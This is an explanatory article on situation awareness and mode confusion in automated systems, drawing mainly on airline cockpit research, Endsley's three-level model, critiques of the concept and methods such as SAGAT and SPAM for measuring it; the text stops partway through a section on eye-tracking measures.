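# Situation awareness and mode confusion: how poor understanding of automation degrades operator performance

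## From flying by hand to supervising a machine

Situation awareness and mode confusion are concepts from human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. Both help explain why people who oversee automated machines often perform badly when they have to step in. Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is around them, what it means and what will happen next. Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about which setting a machine is in or what that setting does. Much of the evidence for both comes from airline pilots, whose work changed sharply in the 1980s when computers took over most of the steering. Researchers have since applied both ideas to power stations, operating theatres, partly automated cars and artificial intelligence.

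An operator is whoever is responsible for a process that a machine partly or wholly controls. Pilots, drivers and workers in the control room of a chemical plant are all operators.

### Instructing, monitoring and stepping in

In supervisory control, an operator controls a process by instructing and monitoring automation instead of acting on the process directly. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the name by analogy with an office. The head of the office gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarise the results for the head. A computer can take the staff's role. Their simplest example is a lift attendant who sees a passenger about to step in and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing. The machinery is only a few relays, but the attendant is already exercising supervisory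 control, because the doors run automatically until a person sees a reason to override them.

In the strict sense of the term, the computer must close a control loop itself. It measures something, compares the measurement with a target, acts, and measures again, without anyone approving each correction. An autopilot holding an altitude does this many times a minute. Sheridan and Hennessy also allow a looser sense, in which the computer only condenses data for display or expands a command into detailed actions without checking the result. They add that the operator may not be able to tell the two apart, because everything the operator sees or does passes through the computer.

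The operator's work then runs in a cycle of five steps: plan what the automation should do, instruct it, monitor it and make small adjustments, intervene when necessary, and learn from the experience for the next plan. Monitoring and adjusting repeat continually, an intervention leads back to new instructions after a longer interval, and the lessons reach planning later still. Compared with steering by hand, the work is intermittent and involves more thinking than movement. Sheridan and Hennessy also accept that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it at once, so the operator depends on what the designers chose to display.

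A wall unit that both heats and cools a room illustrates two more terms. "Heat" and "cool" are modes, which are settings that determine how the machine behaves and what a given input does. With the room at 20 degrees, a request for 24 starts the heater in heat mode and does nothing in cool mode. The operator's mental model is the internal picture he or she uses to explain and predict the unit's behaviour. A mental model can be wrong and still work well enough for years. Many people set a heater to 30 because they expect the room to reach 24 sooner. If the heater can only switch on or off, it warms the room at the same rate at either setting, and they discover the mistake only when the room gets too hot.

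Mental models also guide attention. According to Endsley (2023) in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, people use them to find relevant information, fit it together and project what will happen. Someone with a poor model of a machine is therefore likely to misread the display, and may not even look at the right one.

### The airliner cockpit of the 1980s

Early automated flight decks had electromechanical dials and a simple autopilot, and the pilot did most of the flying by hand. Rudisill writes in *Crew/Automation Interaction in Space Transportation Systems* that manufacturers first added automatic throttles and a common panel for the autopilot's settings. As computers gained speed and memory, manufacturers joined the separate devices into a flight management system (FMS) that could control an entire flight. Screens replaced many of the dials, which gave the "glass cockpit" its name, and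 the automation cut the workload enough for airlines to reduce the flight crew from three to two. The Los Angeles Times (1985) described a Boeing 767 with 135 people aboard that levelled off at 39,000 feet and would "virtually fly itself" for the next five hours, down to the landing. The same article reported a dispute among pilots, manufacturers and safety experts over how far automation should go.

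Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, studied pilots of the Boeing 737-300, a smaller airliner with the same kind of equipment. Their report, *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), describes the parts of the FMS that matter to the crew. Each pilot has a control display unit, a keyboard with a small screen, for entering the route and looking up flight data spread over many pages. The pilots share the mode control panel, which has buttons for selecting modes and knobs for setting target speed, heading, altitude and vertical speed. The automatic throttles adjust engine thrust. A map display shows the programmed route and the aircraft's progress along it. The pilot's main display shows the aircraft's pitch and bank, along with short labels called flight mode annunciations. Pilots have to read these labels to know what the automation is doing, because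 they show which modes are currently controlling pitch, roll and thrust.

Some modes automate more than others. In the two most automatic, lateral navigation and vertical navigation, the system follows a sequence of programmed targets without further input from the crew. In the simpler modes, it follows one target, such as a heading or an altitude, until the pilot changes it. Pilots can combine modes, for instance by letting the computer follow the route while they control the altitude through the panel. Sarter and Woods count at least five ways to change the aircraft's altitude.

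A descent shows how pilots and the computer divide the work. Before it begins, while the aircraft is still cruising, the pilots enter the route on the keyboard, along with any speeds and altitudes they must meet at particular points. The computer uses these to work out a descent path and marks the top of descent, where the descent should begin, on the map. Before the aircraft gets there, a pilot has to dial a lower altitude into the mode control panel. This step is a safeguard, because in vertical navigation the altitude on the panel limits how far the aircraft may climb or descend, regardless of the programmed path. If the pilot forgets, the aircraft stays level past the top of descent and slows down. If the pilot remembers, the automation starts the descent at the marked point, and the crew watch the speed, altitude and mode labels.

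Then an air traffic controller asks for something that is not in the program, perhaps a turn to keep clear of other traffic or a pause at an intermediate altitude. Retyping the route takes time, so the pilot dials the new heading or altitude into the panel and selects a simpler mode. As the aircraft levels off at the new altitude, the automation changes by itself to a mode that holds it there. When the controller clears the flight to continue, the pilot has to select a descent mode again and judge whether the programmed path still makes sense from the aircraft's current position. The crew have chosen modes, entered targets and kept track of which set of instructions governs the aircraft, all without needing to touch the control column.

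Pilots can easily lose track of what the automation is set to do. In one case reported to Sarter and Woods, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but a controller told them to level off at 29,000. They complied but left the old altitude, which had been correct when they entered it, in the computer. No component failed, but because of the outdated altitude the aircraft did not start down at the top of descent, even though the autopilot, automatic throttles and vertical navigation were all engaged. By the time the pilots found the reason, its speed had fallen from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent themselves, the system put the aircraft into a dive of 6,000 feet per minute to regain its intended path. The speed rose to the permitted maximum, and the descent set off an alert at air traffic control.

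### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) had already described the general problem, writing mainly about chemical plants and power stations. She starts from a designer who regards people as unreliable and inefficient and so tries to remove them from the system. The designer automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that usually includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. Her central claim is that automation also takes away the practice and involvement that those tasks require.

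Manual skill is the first thing to decline. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner's output swings above and below the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent months monitoring may have become a beginner again, and will discover this when taking over. By then, something has usually gone wrong with the process and it needs unusual handling, so the operator should be more skilled and less burdened than average, but is likely to be neither.

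Supervising an automated process weakens two kinds of operator knowledge. The first is an understanding of how the process works. People build this by trying things and seeing the results, and they easily recall what they use often, but an operator who only watches gets little chance to do either. The second is a short-lived sense of what the process is doing now and where it is heading. Bainbridge notes that workers in manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to pick up this feel. An operator who has to rescue an automated plant in a hurry doesn't have that time, and so acts on minimal information.

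Bainbridge doubts that operators can be relied on even to watch an automated system and call for help. She cites vigilance experiments in which highly motivated people could not maintain effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installed a computer because it decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, no person can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task" if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

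Better automation therefore makes the operator's job harder. A system that almost never needs its operators gives them none of the regular practice they would get from one with frequent alarms, so it may need the greatest investment in training. She suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible, but concedes that no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen.

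Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* is a five-page argument based on other people's findings, and some parts apply to aircraft better than others. The vigilance result concerns watching a source on which almost nothing happens, so it fits a long cruise or a quiet control room much better than a busy descent. The crew with the outdated cruise altitude had plenty to look at and seem to have had the manual skill to recover, but for a while they could not explain what the automation was doing. The paper has nonetheless become a standard reference in human factors. An editorial for its fortieth anniversary, *Automation, artificial intelligence and robotics*, reported 2,826 citations on Google Scholar.

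### What crews ask of the automation

*Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study in which Earl Wiener of the University of Miami questioned crews flying the Boeing 757 at two American airlines. The pilots were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but less sure how the automation had affected their workload, the errors crews made and their ability to manage the flight. Wiener summed up his results in three questions that, according to Sarter and Woods, he found to be the most common in glass cockpits: "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" The first became a proverb among pilots, and FlightGlobal described it as the most frequent remark between them since the new cockpits arrived.

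In *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit*, Wiener found that the systems worked "as advertised" and with high reliability, which rules out unreliable equipment as the explanation. Pilots now had less physical work but more planning, choosing between alternatives and monitoring to do. Rudisill, drawing on Wiener, adds that workload fell mostly in quiet phases such as cruise, while the approach, already busy, often became busier because crews had to reprogram the computer during it.

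Rudisill reports that pilots say automation has generally improved safety, and none of this shows that it made flying more dangerous overall. But Endsley cites a study by Valerie Gawron that found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had serious trouble understanding and working with the automation. The count gives no accident rate and leaves out the accidents that automation prevented, but it shows that the confusion behind Wiener's questions can end in a crash.

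Two accounts of that confusion have shaped the field. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, argues that monitoring automation erodes operators' knowledge of the situation through poor displays, lapses of attention and a loss of mental engagement, so that they notice trouble late and are slow to take over. Sarter and Woods focus on how the machine's design makes its behaviour hard to follow. They point to a growing number of modes that interact and sometimes change without an instruction, displays that give weak feedback about those modes, and gaps in pilots' mental models that show up when something unusual happens.

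## Endsley's three levels of situation awareness

In 1988, Endsley defined situation awareness (SA) as "the perception of the elements in the environment within a volume of time ..." (Level 1), "the comprehension of their meaning" (Level 2) and "the projection of their status in the near future" (Level 3). The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review of how people work with AI systems, still starts from this definition.

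The elements are the things an operator must know about to do a particular job. In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley listed several dozen for pilots. They include terrain, other aircraft, weather, altitude, speed, fuel, radio settings and the modes of the automation, as well as threats for fighter pilots. Some entries, such as the projected landing time or the effect of a fault on the aircraft's performance, already require comprehension or projection.

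The phrase "within a volume of time and space" in the definition limits how much an operator must know, since no supervisor of a complex system can know everything. A pilot about to land needs to know about a storm over the airport, but not about one the aircraft passed an hour ago. The boundary depends on the task and on how soon something could matter. It may be hundreds of miles ahead during the cruise, but only a few miles ahead just before landing.

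### A descent with one level missing

Suppose an airliner is descending on autopilot towards a runway near sea level. It is at 14,000 feet and covers five nautical miles a minute. The controller has cleared it to 11,000 feet for now, and the pilot has set that altitude on the mode control panel. Then the controller offers a shortcut that leaves only 30 miles to fly.

The pilot has Level 1 awareness after correctly reading the altitude, speed, distance and panel setting. But the aircraft is at 14,000 feet with 30 miles left, and an airliner usually needs about three miles to lose 1,000 feet. It would need 42 miles to descend, so it is 4,000 feet too high. A pilot who knows all the numbers but does not see this has Level 1 without Level 2. There may be no warning, because each reading is normal by itself.

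Now suppose the pilot does see it and sets a steeper descent of 2,500 feet a minute, which would be just enough. The pilot understands the present situation (Level 2) but has not thought about what the autopilot will do at 11,000 feet (Level 3). After 72 seconds the aircraft levels off there, still 3,000 feet too high with 24 miles to go. If the pilot needs another minute to get permission to go lower and restart the descent, the excess grows to about 4,700 feet, more than at the beginning. A pilot with all three levels would have asked for a lower altitude as soon as the controller offered the short cut.

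### How people build the picture

Endsley (1995), in *Toward a theory of situation awareness in dynamic systems*, described the mental processes behind the three levels. These processes are limited by attention, because a person can take in only a few things at once, and by working memory, where people can hold and combine a small amount of information for a few seconds. A beginner relies on both throughout the descent. He or she reads the altitude, remembers it while looking for the distance, does the calculation, and then tries to imagine the next few minutes, all while the readings are changing.

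Long-term memory relieves much of this load. Experienced pilots have a mental model of how the aircraft behaves, and they have also stored schemata, which are patterns of typical situations, such as "high and close in". A pilot who recognises a pattern knows at once what the readings mean and what usually follows. When no stored pattern fits, the pilot can use the mental model to reason about what the aircraft will do. The model also supplies default values for facts the pilot has not checked. These defaults save time and are usually right, but they mislead when something is unusual. As a task becomes automatic with practice, it needs little attention, but the person also becomes less likely to notice anything new about it.

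An operator's current goal activates a mental model, which guides what information the operator looks for and how they interpret it. For example, an altitude of 14,000 feet is good for a pilot who needs to clear a mountain but bad for one who needs to land in 30 miles. Something conspicuous, such as an alarm, can also catch the operator's attention and lead to a change of goal. Endsley describes operators as constantly alternating between these two processes. An operator who follows only the current goal will miss signs that it is the wrong one, but reacting to every signal would keep them from finishing any task.

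Expectations affect what people perceive. Pilots form them from the briefing, the programmed route and previous flights. Expectations help people notice expected information quickly and interpret it with little effort, but they also make it easy to perceive something that is not there. For example, a pilot who expects clearance to 7,000 feet may hear "seven" when the controller says "eleven".

The operator then decides and acts, which changes the situation and produces new information. When the pilot steepens the descent and watches the altitude fall, the feedback updates the pilot's picture of this flight. An unexpected response from the aircraft may also correct the pilot's mental model. In Endsley's theory, operators therefore have to keep rebuilding their SA, and each action is a chance to check it.

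In Endsley's theory, automation is one of the system features that affect this process, along with the interface, complexity, and the workload and stress the system creates. Endsley traces how information gets from the world to the operator. Sensors pick up part of what is happening, the interface displays part of what the sensors pick up, and the operator takes in part of what the interface displays. The operator also gets some information outside the system, by looking out the window or from a colleague. Errors can occur at every step, and the more work the machine does, the more the operator depends on information that comes through it.

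The flight management system (FMS) supported one of the pilots' goals but neglected another. According to Endsley, it gave them a clear picture of their path across the ground, which she calls good local situation awareness (SA). It did not show the vertical path directly or compare the aircraft's height with the terrain below. Pilots therefore had less help with global SA, her term for an understanding across all their goals that lets them recognise when a different one has become urgent. Automation can also reduce the operator's involvement and therefore the chance to learn from feedback, which is the core of the out-of-the-loop problem.

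### The automation is part of the situation

In the example, the pilot knew where the aircraft was and why that was a problem, but failed at Level 3 by not foreseeing how the autopilot would respond to the setting on the panel. Endsley's list of elements accordingly includes flight modes and automation, as well as any deviation from the correct settings.

All three levels apply to the automation as well as to the flight. At Level 1, the pilot reads the mode label and the altitude of 11,000 on the panel. At Level 2, the pilot understands that this altitude limits the descent regardless of the path the computer has calculated. At Level 3, the pilot expects the aircraft to level off in 72 seconds. Wiener's three questions, about what the automation is doing, why, and what it will do next, follow the same order.

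A crew can be aware of the state of the flight without understanding the automation. The crew with the outdated cruise altitude could see that they had not started descending, but to explain why, they needed to know what information the computer was using. The National Academies report lists the information a system is using among the things people need to know about an AI system, along with its status and its current and projected performance.

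A crew also has to get knowledge to the person who needs it. Endsley defines team SA as the degree to which each member has the SA their responsibilities require. If the pilot on the radio knows that the route is now shorter but the pilot managing the descent does not, the crew lacks team SA.

### Awareness, decisions and outcomes

Endsley distinguishes SA from attention and workload, which people often confuse with it. Attention is one way to acquire SA but does not guarantee it. Bainbridge's log-keeping operators, for instance, could look at the right instruments and take nothing in. Workload is the demand a task places on a person. Too much can leave no time to keep up, but a busy pilot may still understand the flight very well, while a bored one with almost nothing to do may understand it poorly. In her talk, Endsley says it is best for people to be involved in the task and aware of the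 situation without being overloaded.

Decision and performance come after SA in the model, and each can go wrong separately. A pilot may understand that the aircraft is too high but choose a bad remedy, or choose a good one and carry it out badly. The controller may also refuse a lower altitude because another aircraft is in the way. A pilot who has noticed nothing may still get a longer route for an unrelated reason, gain the missing 12 miles and land normally. Good SA therefore makes a good outcome more likely but doesn't ensure it, and nobody can infer an operator's SA from the outcome alone.

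The National Academies report cites a meta-analysis by Endsley that found 47 studies, in a variety of fields, in which SA predicted performance. That number counts only positive results, so it does not show how often researchers looked for a connection and found none. The separation between the stages is also relevant to critics' objection that "loss of SA" is circular when the only evidence for it is the accident it is supposed to explain.

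### What kinds of error pilots report

Endsley also used the levels to classify errors. The categories below are hers, and the examples continue the descent.

| Level | Type of error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information is not available | No display shows the distance left to fly |
| 1 | Information is hard to detect or distinguish | Glare hides the mode label |
| 1 | Failure to monitor or observe it | The pilot is typing in a route and does not look at the altitude |
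| 1 | Misperception | The pilot reads 11,000 as 10,000 |
| 1 | Memory loss | The pilot forgets which altitude the controller gave |
| 2 | Missing or incomplete mental model | A new pilot does not know how much distance a descent takes |
| 2 | Wrong mental model | The pilot applies the logic of a previous type of aircraft |
| 2 | Over-reliance on default values | The pilot assumes the usual, longer route |
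| 3 | Missing or incomplete mental model | The pilot does not know that the autopilot will stop at the altitude on the panel |
| 3 | Over-projection of current trends | The pilot expects the present rate of descent to continue to the runway |

Jones and Endsley (1996), in *Sources of situation awareness errors in aviation*, applied this taxonomy to pilots' reports in the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a NASA database of incidents that American aviation workers report voluntarily. They found that 76% of the SA errors were at Level 1, where pilots failed to perceive needed information. About 20% were at Level 2 and 3% at Level 3. The most common type, at 35% of all the errors, was a failure to monitor or observe available information. By these figures, pilots miss information far more often than they misjudge what it means, so displays and attention management would be the first things to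 improve.

The percentages are weaker evidence about causes than they appear. Reporting is voluntary, and people can only report errors they eventually discovered. The database probably undercounts Level 2 errors, because a pilot who misunderstands the automation may never find out, whereas a missed reading is noticed as soon as someone looks again. It also has no data from uneventful flights for comparison, and pilots miss readings on those too. The 76% is a share of the errors in reported incidents, so it doesn't measure how often pilots make such errors or how likely one is to lead to an incident.

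The share of errors at each level also depends on how analysts classify each incident report. *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* (Schulz, Krautheim and colleagues, 2016) applied Endsley's taxonomy to anonymous reports from German hospitals. Two experts found an SA error in 163 of the 200 cases and put 76 at Level 1, 63 at Level 2 and 24 at Level 3. Level 1 (perception) errors made up 47% of the total, against 76% in aviation. The experts initially agreed in 90% of cases on whether there was an SA error, but in only 67% on its level. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.48 for the level.

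When errors at different levels were connected, the experts recorded only the most basic, which also raised Level 1's share of the total. If staff did not use the sensor that measures oxygen in the blood and then failed to understand that the patient's oxygen was falling, the case counted as a perception error. Other cases did not contain enough detail for the experts to identify the level. In one, a doctor who had just taken over a patient changed an infusion bag and unintentionally flushed leftover adrenaline into the bloodstream, which raised the patient's systolic blood pressure to 250. The experts could not tell whether nobody had mentioned the adrenaline or the doctor had forgotten it.

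In Endsley's theory, mental models direct attention, so a pilot may miss available information because they misunderstand the autopilot. An analyst may record this as a Level 1 error, a failure to observe available information. Faulty understanding could therefore play a large role even if a large share of errors are classified as Level 1.

Broader claims about accidents have the same weakness. Endsley's talk cites her finding that SA problems were a major causal factor in 88% of the major-airline accidents associated with human error between 1989 and 1992. It also cites a review by Hartel, Smith and Prince that found poor SA to be the leading cause in 175 military aviation mishaps, though *Situation Awareness and Team Performance* puts the number reviewed at more than 200. Both studies start from accidents and look back for what the crew did not know, and such gaps are easy to find in hindsight.

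### Sarter and Woods on an ill-defined idea

Three years after Endsley's definition appeared, the field had not agreed on it. Sarter and Woods (1991) subtitled their paper *Situation awareness* "A critical but ill-defined phenomenon". They considered the phenomenon important but complained that people used the term intuitively and that "a commonly accepted definition" was "still missing".

Sarter and Woods defined SA as the accessibility of a comprehensive and coherent picture of the situation, which the person keeps updating through repeated assessments. Unlike Endsley, who defined SA by what an operator perceives, understands and foresees, they emphasized whether the operator can retrieve and combine the relevant knowledge quickly enough when events call for it.

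A pilot may have dialled in 11,000 feet ten minutes ago and not thought about it since. If the pilot remembers the setting as soon as the controller offers the short cut, he or she has SA in Sarter and Woods's sense, even though he or she might have been unable to state it when asked a minute earlier. Another pilot may be able to state the setting when asked but fail to think of it when it matters. In Endsley's terms, this pilot has Level 1 SA but lacks Level 3. Sarter and Woods would look for the cause in retrieval, since the pilot knew the setting but did not recall it in time.

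The two conceptions also treat time differently. For Endsley, time limits what is relevant, and Level 3 involves looking ahead. Sarter and Woods give more weight to how a situation develops, including how an earlier event can take on new meaning later. The crew with the outdated cruise altitude, for example, had to connect the missed descent with something they had done much earlier to understand it. Endsley's theory can account for this because it includes memory and mental models, but her three levels do not identify it separately.

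This difference affects how researchers study SA. Sarter and Woods called for simulated flights in which a complex problem develops over time, with less disruptive ways of probing what the pilot knows. A researcher could leave an outdated entry in the computer, let the flight continue, and see whether the pilot recognizes its relevance to the current situation in time to act.

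## Can situation awareness be measured, and does it explain anything?

Accident reports often cite a crew's "loss of situation awareness" as a cause. Sidney Dekker (2015) writes in *The danger of losing situation awareness* that 85% of the reports Australia's transport safety bureau produced in 1996 referred to such a loss. Dekker and several other human factors researchers doubt that the phrase explains anything. Defenders of the concept answer that situation awareness can be measured before anyone knows how a flight will end.

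### The circular explanation

Suppose the airliner in the earlier example levels off at 11,000 feet, reaches the airport too high and too fast, and runs off the end of the runway. An investigator might reason as follows:

1. The aircraft ran off the runway.
2. A crew that understood how high it was would have corrected the descent in time, so this crew had lost SA.
3. The aircraft ran off the runway because the crew had lost SA.

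The accident is the only evidence for the lost SA in step 2, and step 3 uses the lost SA to explain the accident. Any accident of this kind would lead to the same conclusion, so the conclusion cannot be proved wrong, and it gives the airline and the manufacturer nothing to fix. The objection holds only if the investigator has no evidence of what the crew knew except how the flight ended.

John Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness: Proceed with Caution*, warned that people who treat SA as an object inside the operator risk making it "the cause of itself". He accepted SA as a description. Saying that pilots often lose track of their height is useful because it can lead researchers to look for the cockpit features that make this happen. The reasoning becomes circular when the description is used as the explanation, and adding another concept may only lengthen the circle. In an example Dekker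 credits to Flach, the added concept is complacency, the idea that people stop watching a machine closely because they trust it. The crew is said to have lost SA because it was complacent, and its loss of SA is then used as proof that it was complacent.

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, make a more general criticism, using complacency as their main example. A folk model is roughly an everyday notion that people use as if it were a scientific one. Dekker and Hollnagel argue that such a model replaces one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that no observation can refute it, and that people stretch it to cover situations it was never meant for. They recommend paying less attention to inferred states of mind and more to how people perform. An investigator of the runway accident who followed this advice would report when the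 pilots changed the panel setting and how long they waited before asking for a lower altitude, and would leave out "lost SA".

### Judging a crew with the outcome known

Dekker also objects that a crew's "loss of SA" is merely the difference between what the crew knew then and what the investigator knows now. If a pilot has to keep track of 40 of the elements on Endsley's list and is right about 95% of them, two are wrong or missing at any given moment, usually with no consequences. After an accident, the investigator knows which element mattered and can nearly always show that the crew missed it or reacted too late.

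*Perspectives on Human Error*, by Woods and Cook, describes experiments that Baruch Fischhoff began in the 1970s on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgement. Participants read about an event and estimated how likely various outcomes had been. Some had already been told the "actual" outcome, which varied between groups. Although the experimenters told them to ignore it, they still rated that outcome as more likely than people who had been told none did. Warning them about the effect did not remove it. People also overestimated what others could have known beforehand, and misremembered what they themselves had known.

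People also judge the same conduct more harshly when they know it ended badly. In an experiment by Caplan, Posner and Cheney, anaesthetists assessed the care in several cases, each described identically except for whether the patient had come to harm. They consistently rated the care as substandard when the outcome was bad and as acceptable when it was neutral. An investigator who decides that a crew "should have known" is subject to the same bias, and trying to be fair is not enough to remove it.

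Dekker is most concerned about how the term is used outside research. He mentions a criminal trial in which the prosecution argued that an operator had lost SA and was therefore negligent in an accident that killed two people. This argument treated SA as a duty and the loss of it as an offence. He also imagines a lawyer questioning a doctor whose patient has died. The lawyer reads out a sentence from a medical journal saying that accurate SA is integral to optimal performance, and the doctor agrees. The lawyer then asks whether the doctor knew that the same combination of drugs had caused problems for this patient 18 years earlier, in another state. The doctor did not know, and so has failed to meet a standard that he or she just accepted.

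*The danger of losing situation awareness* makes this argument partly on ethical grounds. The courtroom examples do not show that SA is a bad concept, because lawyers can misuse a sound one. Endsley's classification of errors begins with information that was unavailable or hard to detect, which points to the designer at least as much as to the pilot. But a label that describes only the pilot's state of mind makes it easy to overlook the designer's role.

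Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, extend the criticism to the whole discipline. They argue that human factors has always compared people with machines, and so treats variability in human performance as a defect to remove through training, procedures, design or automation. Designers rely on an imagined picture of the work, and the people doing it have to make up the difference. In one example, from an earlier study of heart operations, anaesthetic teams worked out an elaborate routine of plugging in cables, labelling channels and arranging windows before each case, because otherwise they could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure on the new monitors. Few people notice such improvisation until it fails, and then, Hollnagel and Dekker say, people accuse the user of not being perfect, as some did after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They do not discuss SA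 itself, and their argument does not show that it is unmeasurable. It does apply to investigators who find that SA was "lost", because they are comparing the crew with an imagined operator who misses nothing.

### Stopping the simulation to ask

Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens defended the concept in 2008. They argued that the world has a true state, that researchers can compare an operator's understanding with it separately from measuring performance, and that many experiments had done so. If they are right, step 2 of the circular argument does not have to depend on the outcome. Endsley (2015), in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings*, also argued that much of the criticism of her model came from misreading it.

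The best-known method is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley devised. Researchers first analyse the job to find out what the operator needs to know, and write questions about it. They then freeze a simulated flight at a moment the pilot cannot predict and blank the displays. The pilot answers questions about the situation, and the flight continues. The researchers compare the answers with the simulator's record or with the judgement of an expert who has all the information.

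For example, suppose researchers freeze the earlier descent after 36 seconds. The aircraft is at 12,500 feet, descending at 2,500 feet a minute, with 27 miles left to fly and the mode control panel set to 11,000 feet. They accept any altitude within 300 feet of the true one.

| Question | Level | True answer | Pilot's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is your altitude? | 1 | 12,500 feet | 12,400 feet | 1 |
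| What altitude does the panel show? | 1 | 11,000 feet | 11,000 feet | 1 |
| Are you too high, too low or about right for landing? | 2 | Too high | Too high | 1 |
| What will your altitude be in one minute? | 3 | 11,000 feet | 10,000 feet | 0 |

The pilot scores two out of two at Level 1 (perception), one out of one at Level 2 (comprehension) and zero out of one at Level 3 (projection). The total of 75% would hide the pilot's mistaken expectation that the descent will continue past the altitude on the panel. Endsley therefore recommends analysing each level or each question separately. A single freeze gives little data, so researchers pool many. If 12 pilots each answer the Level 3 question at three freezes, there are 36 answers. If 15 are right with the old display and 27 with a new one, the scores are 42% and 75%. Without waiting for the flights to end, the researchers can test whether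 the difference is larger than chance would produce.

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the task keeps running and the displays stay on. The researcher, or a colleague playing an air traffic controller, asks one question at a time, and the pilot can delay answering until a suitable moment. The researcher scores both accuracy and response time. Asked whether the aircraft will be below 10,500 feet in a minute, one pilot might correctly say "no" after two seconds, while another might look at the panel, work it out and give the same answer after seven. The faster pilot had the answer ready or knew exactly where to find it.

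The two methods suit different ideas of SA. SAGAT tests what the operator has in mind when the displays disappear. A pilot who has stopped thinking about the panel setting but would check it at the right moment gets no credit. SPAM would give that pilot some credit, which brings it closer to Sarter and Woods's definition of SA as knowledge a person can retrieve when needed. But a slow answer in SPAM may only mean that the pilot was busy, and a pilot who waits for a quiet moment will be answering about the easiest part of the flight to follow.

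### How good are the scores?

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, examined 243 studies that used these methods. She found that SAGAT and SPAM predicted performance about equally well, but SAGAT was more sensitive. She defined sensitivity as the share of studies in which a method detected a difference in SA that the researchers had theoretical reasons to expect. It was 94% for SAGAT and 64% for SPAM.

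*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a later review that combines 14 earlier ones, explains that the 94% covers 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended, with freezes during the scenario, enough participants and separate analysis by level or question. Across all 152 studies, the figure was 85.5%. Sensitivity in this sense also assumes that the researchers' expectations were correct. If a new display did not improve SA, a good measure should find no difference, but the calculation counts that as a failure. Researchers also publish expected results more readily than null results, which would raise the figure for any measure.

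Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, criticized how Endsley's review (first published online in 2019) assessed the link between SA and performance. The review scored and selected results by whether they were statistically significant, which makes an effect look larger than it is. A study with 20 participants has to find a correlation of at least 0.44, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, to reach the usual threshold for significance. If the true correlation between SA and performance is 0.2, averaging only the positive results that reach the threshold will give more than twice the true value. The objection is serious because defenders of SA rely on the link to performance to show that the concept can be tested, and such a filter removes the results that would count against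 it.

*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, did find a moderate association between better SA and better performance. In psychology, "moderate" usually means a correlation of about 0.3. If it does here, differences in SA account for about a tenth of the variance in performance (0.3 squared is 0.09). Endsley's theory allows for a loose relationship, but one this loose does not support inferring bad SA from a bad result.

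SAGAT has other problems. Blanking the displays could turn it into a memory test, although Endsley's review found no relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory. The freezes could also disturb the task, but none of the 11 studies that checked for this found that SAGAT worsened performance or workload, while 6 of 15 studies of SPAM did find such effects. *Measuring Situation Awareness* also cites reviewers who worry that a freeze may change the operator's SA, for instance by hinting at what to look at next. There is little evidence that SAGAT is reliable. One review found reliability reported in only two of five SAGAT studies, and in a study of nursing students the questions' internal consistency ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. *Measuring Situation Awareness* still concludes that SAGAT is currently the best choice, mainly because it has the most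 evidence of validity, though much of that evidence comes from reviews by Endsley, who invented SAGAT.

### What operators think they know

The easiest method is to ask operators to rate their own SA. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), they do this on a set of scales after the task. This avoids interrupting the task, but the ratings do not seem to measure SA. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* describes Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies, which found that self-rated SA was only very weakly related to objective SA.

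People rarely learn which facts they missed, and they cannot account for unknown facts when rating their own SA. The pilot in the example would probably give a high rating, since he or she knew the altitude, the panel setting and the need to descend faster, and had no reason to suspect a gap in the projection. Self-ratings track confidence and workload more closely than actual knowledge. Endsley also points out that poor SA does not always lead to a bad outcome, so people who missed something without consequence have little chance to correct their opinion of their own SA.

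According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, people may also rate their SA higher than it was if they have just done well, and lower if they have done badly. Interviews with surviving pilots have the same weakness. A pilot who tells investigators "I lost the picture" is rating their own SA after an accident, so the statement may be true but isn't independent of the outcome.

### Reading SA from the eyes and brain

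A physiological measure would avoid both freezing the simulation and asking operators to rate themselves. Eye trackers record where operators look, but looking is only part of perception (Level 1). Of ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it, four found a significant correlation.

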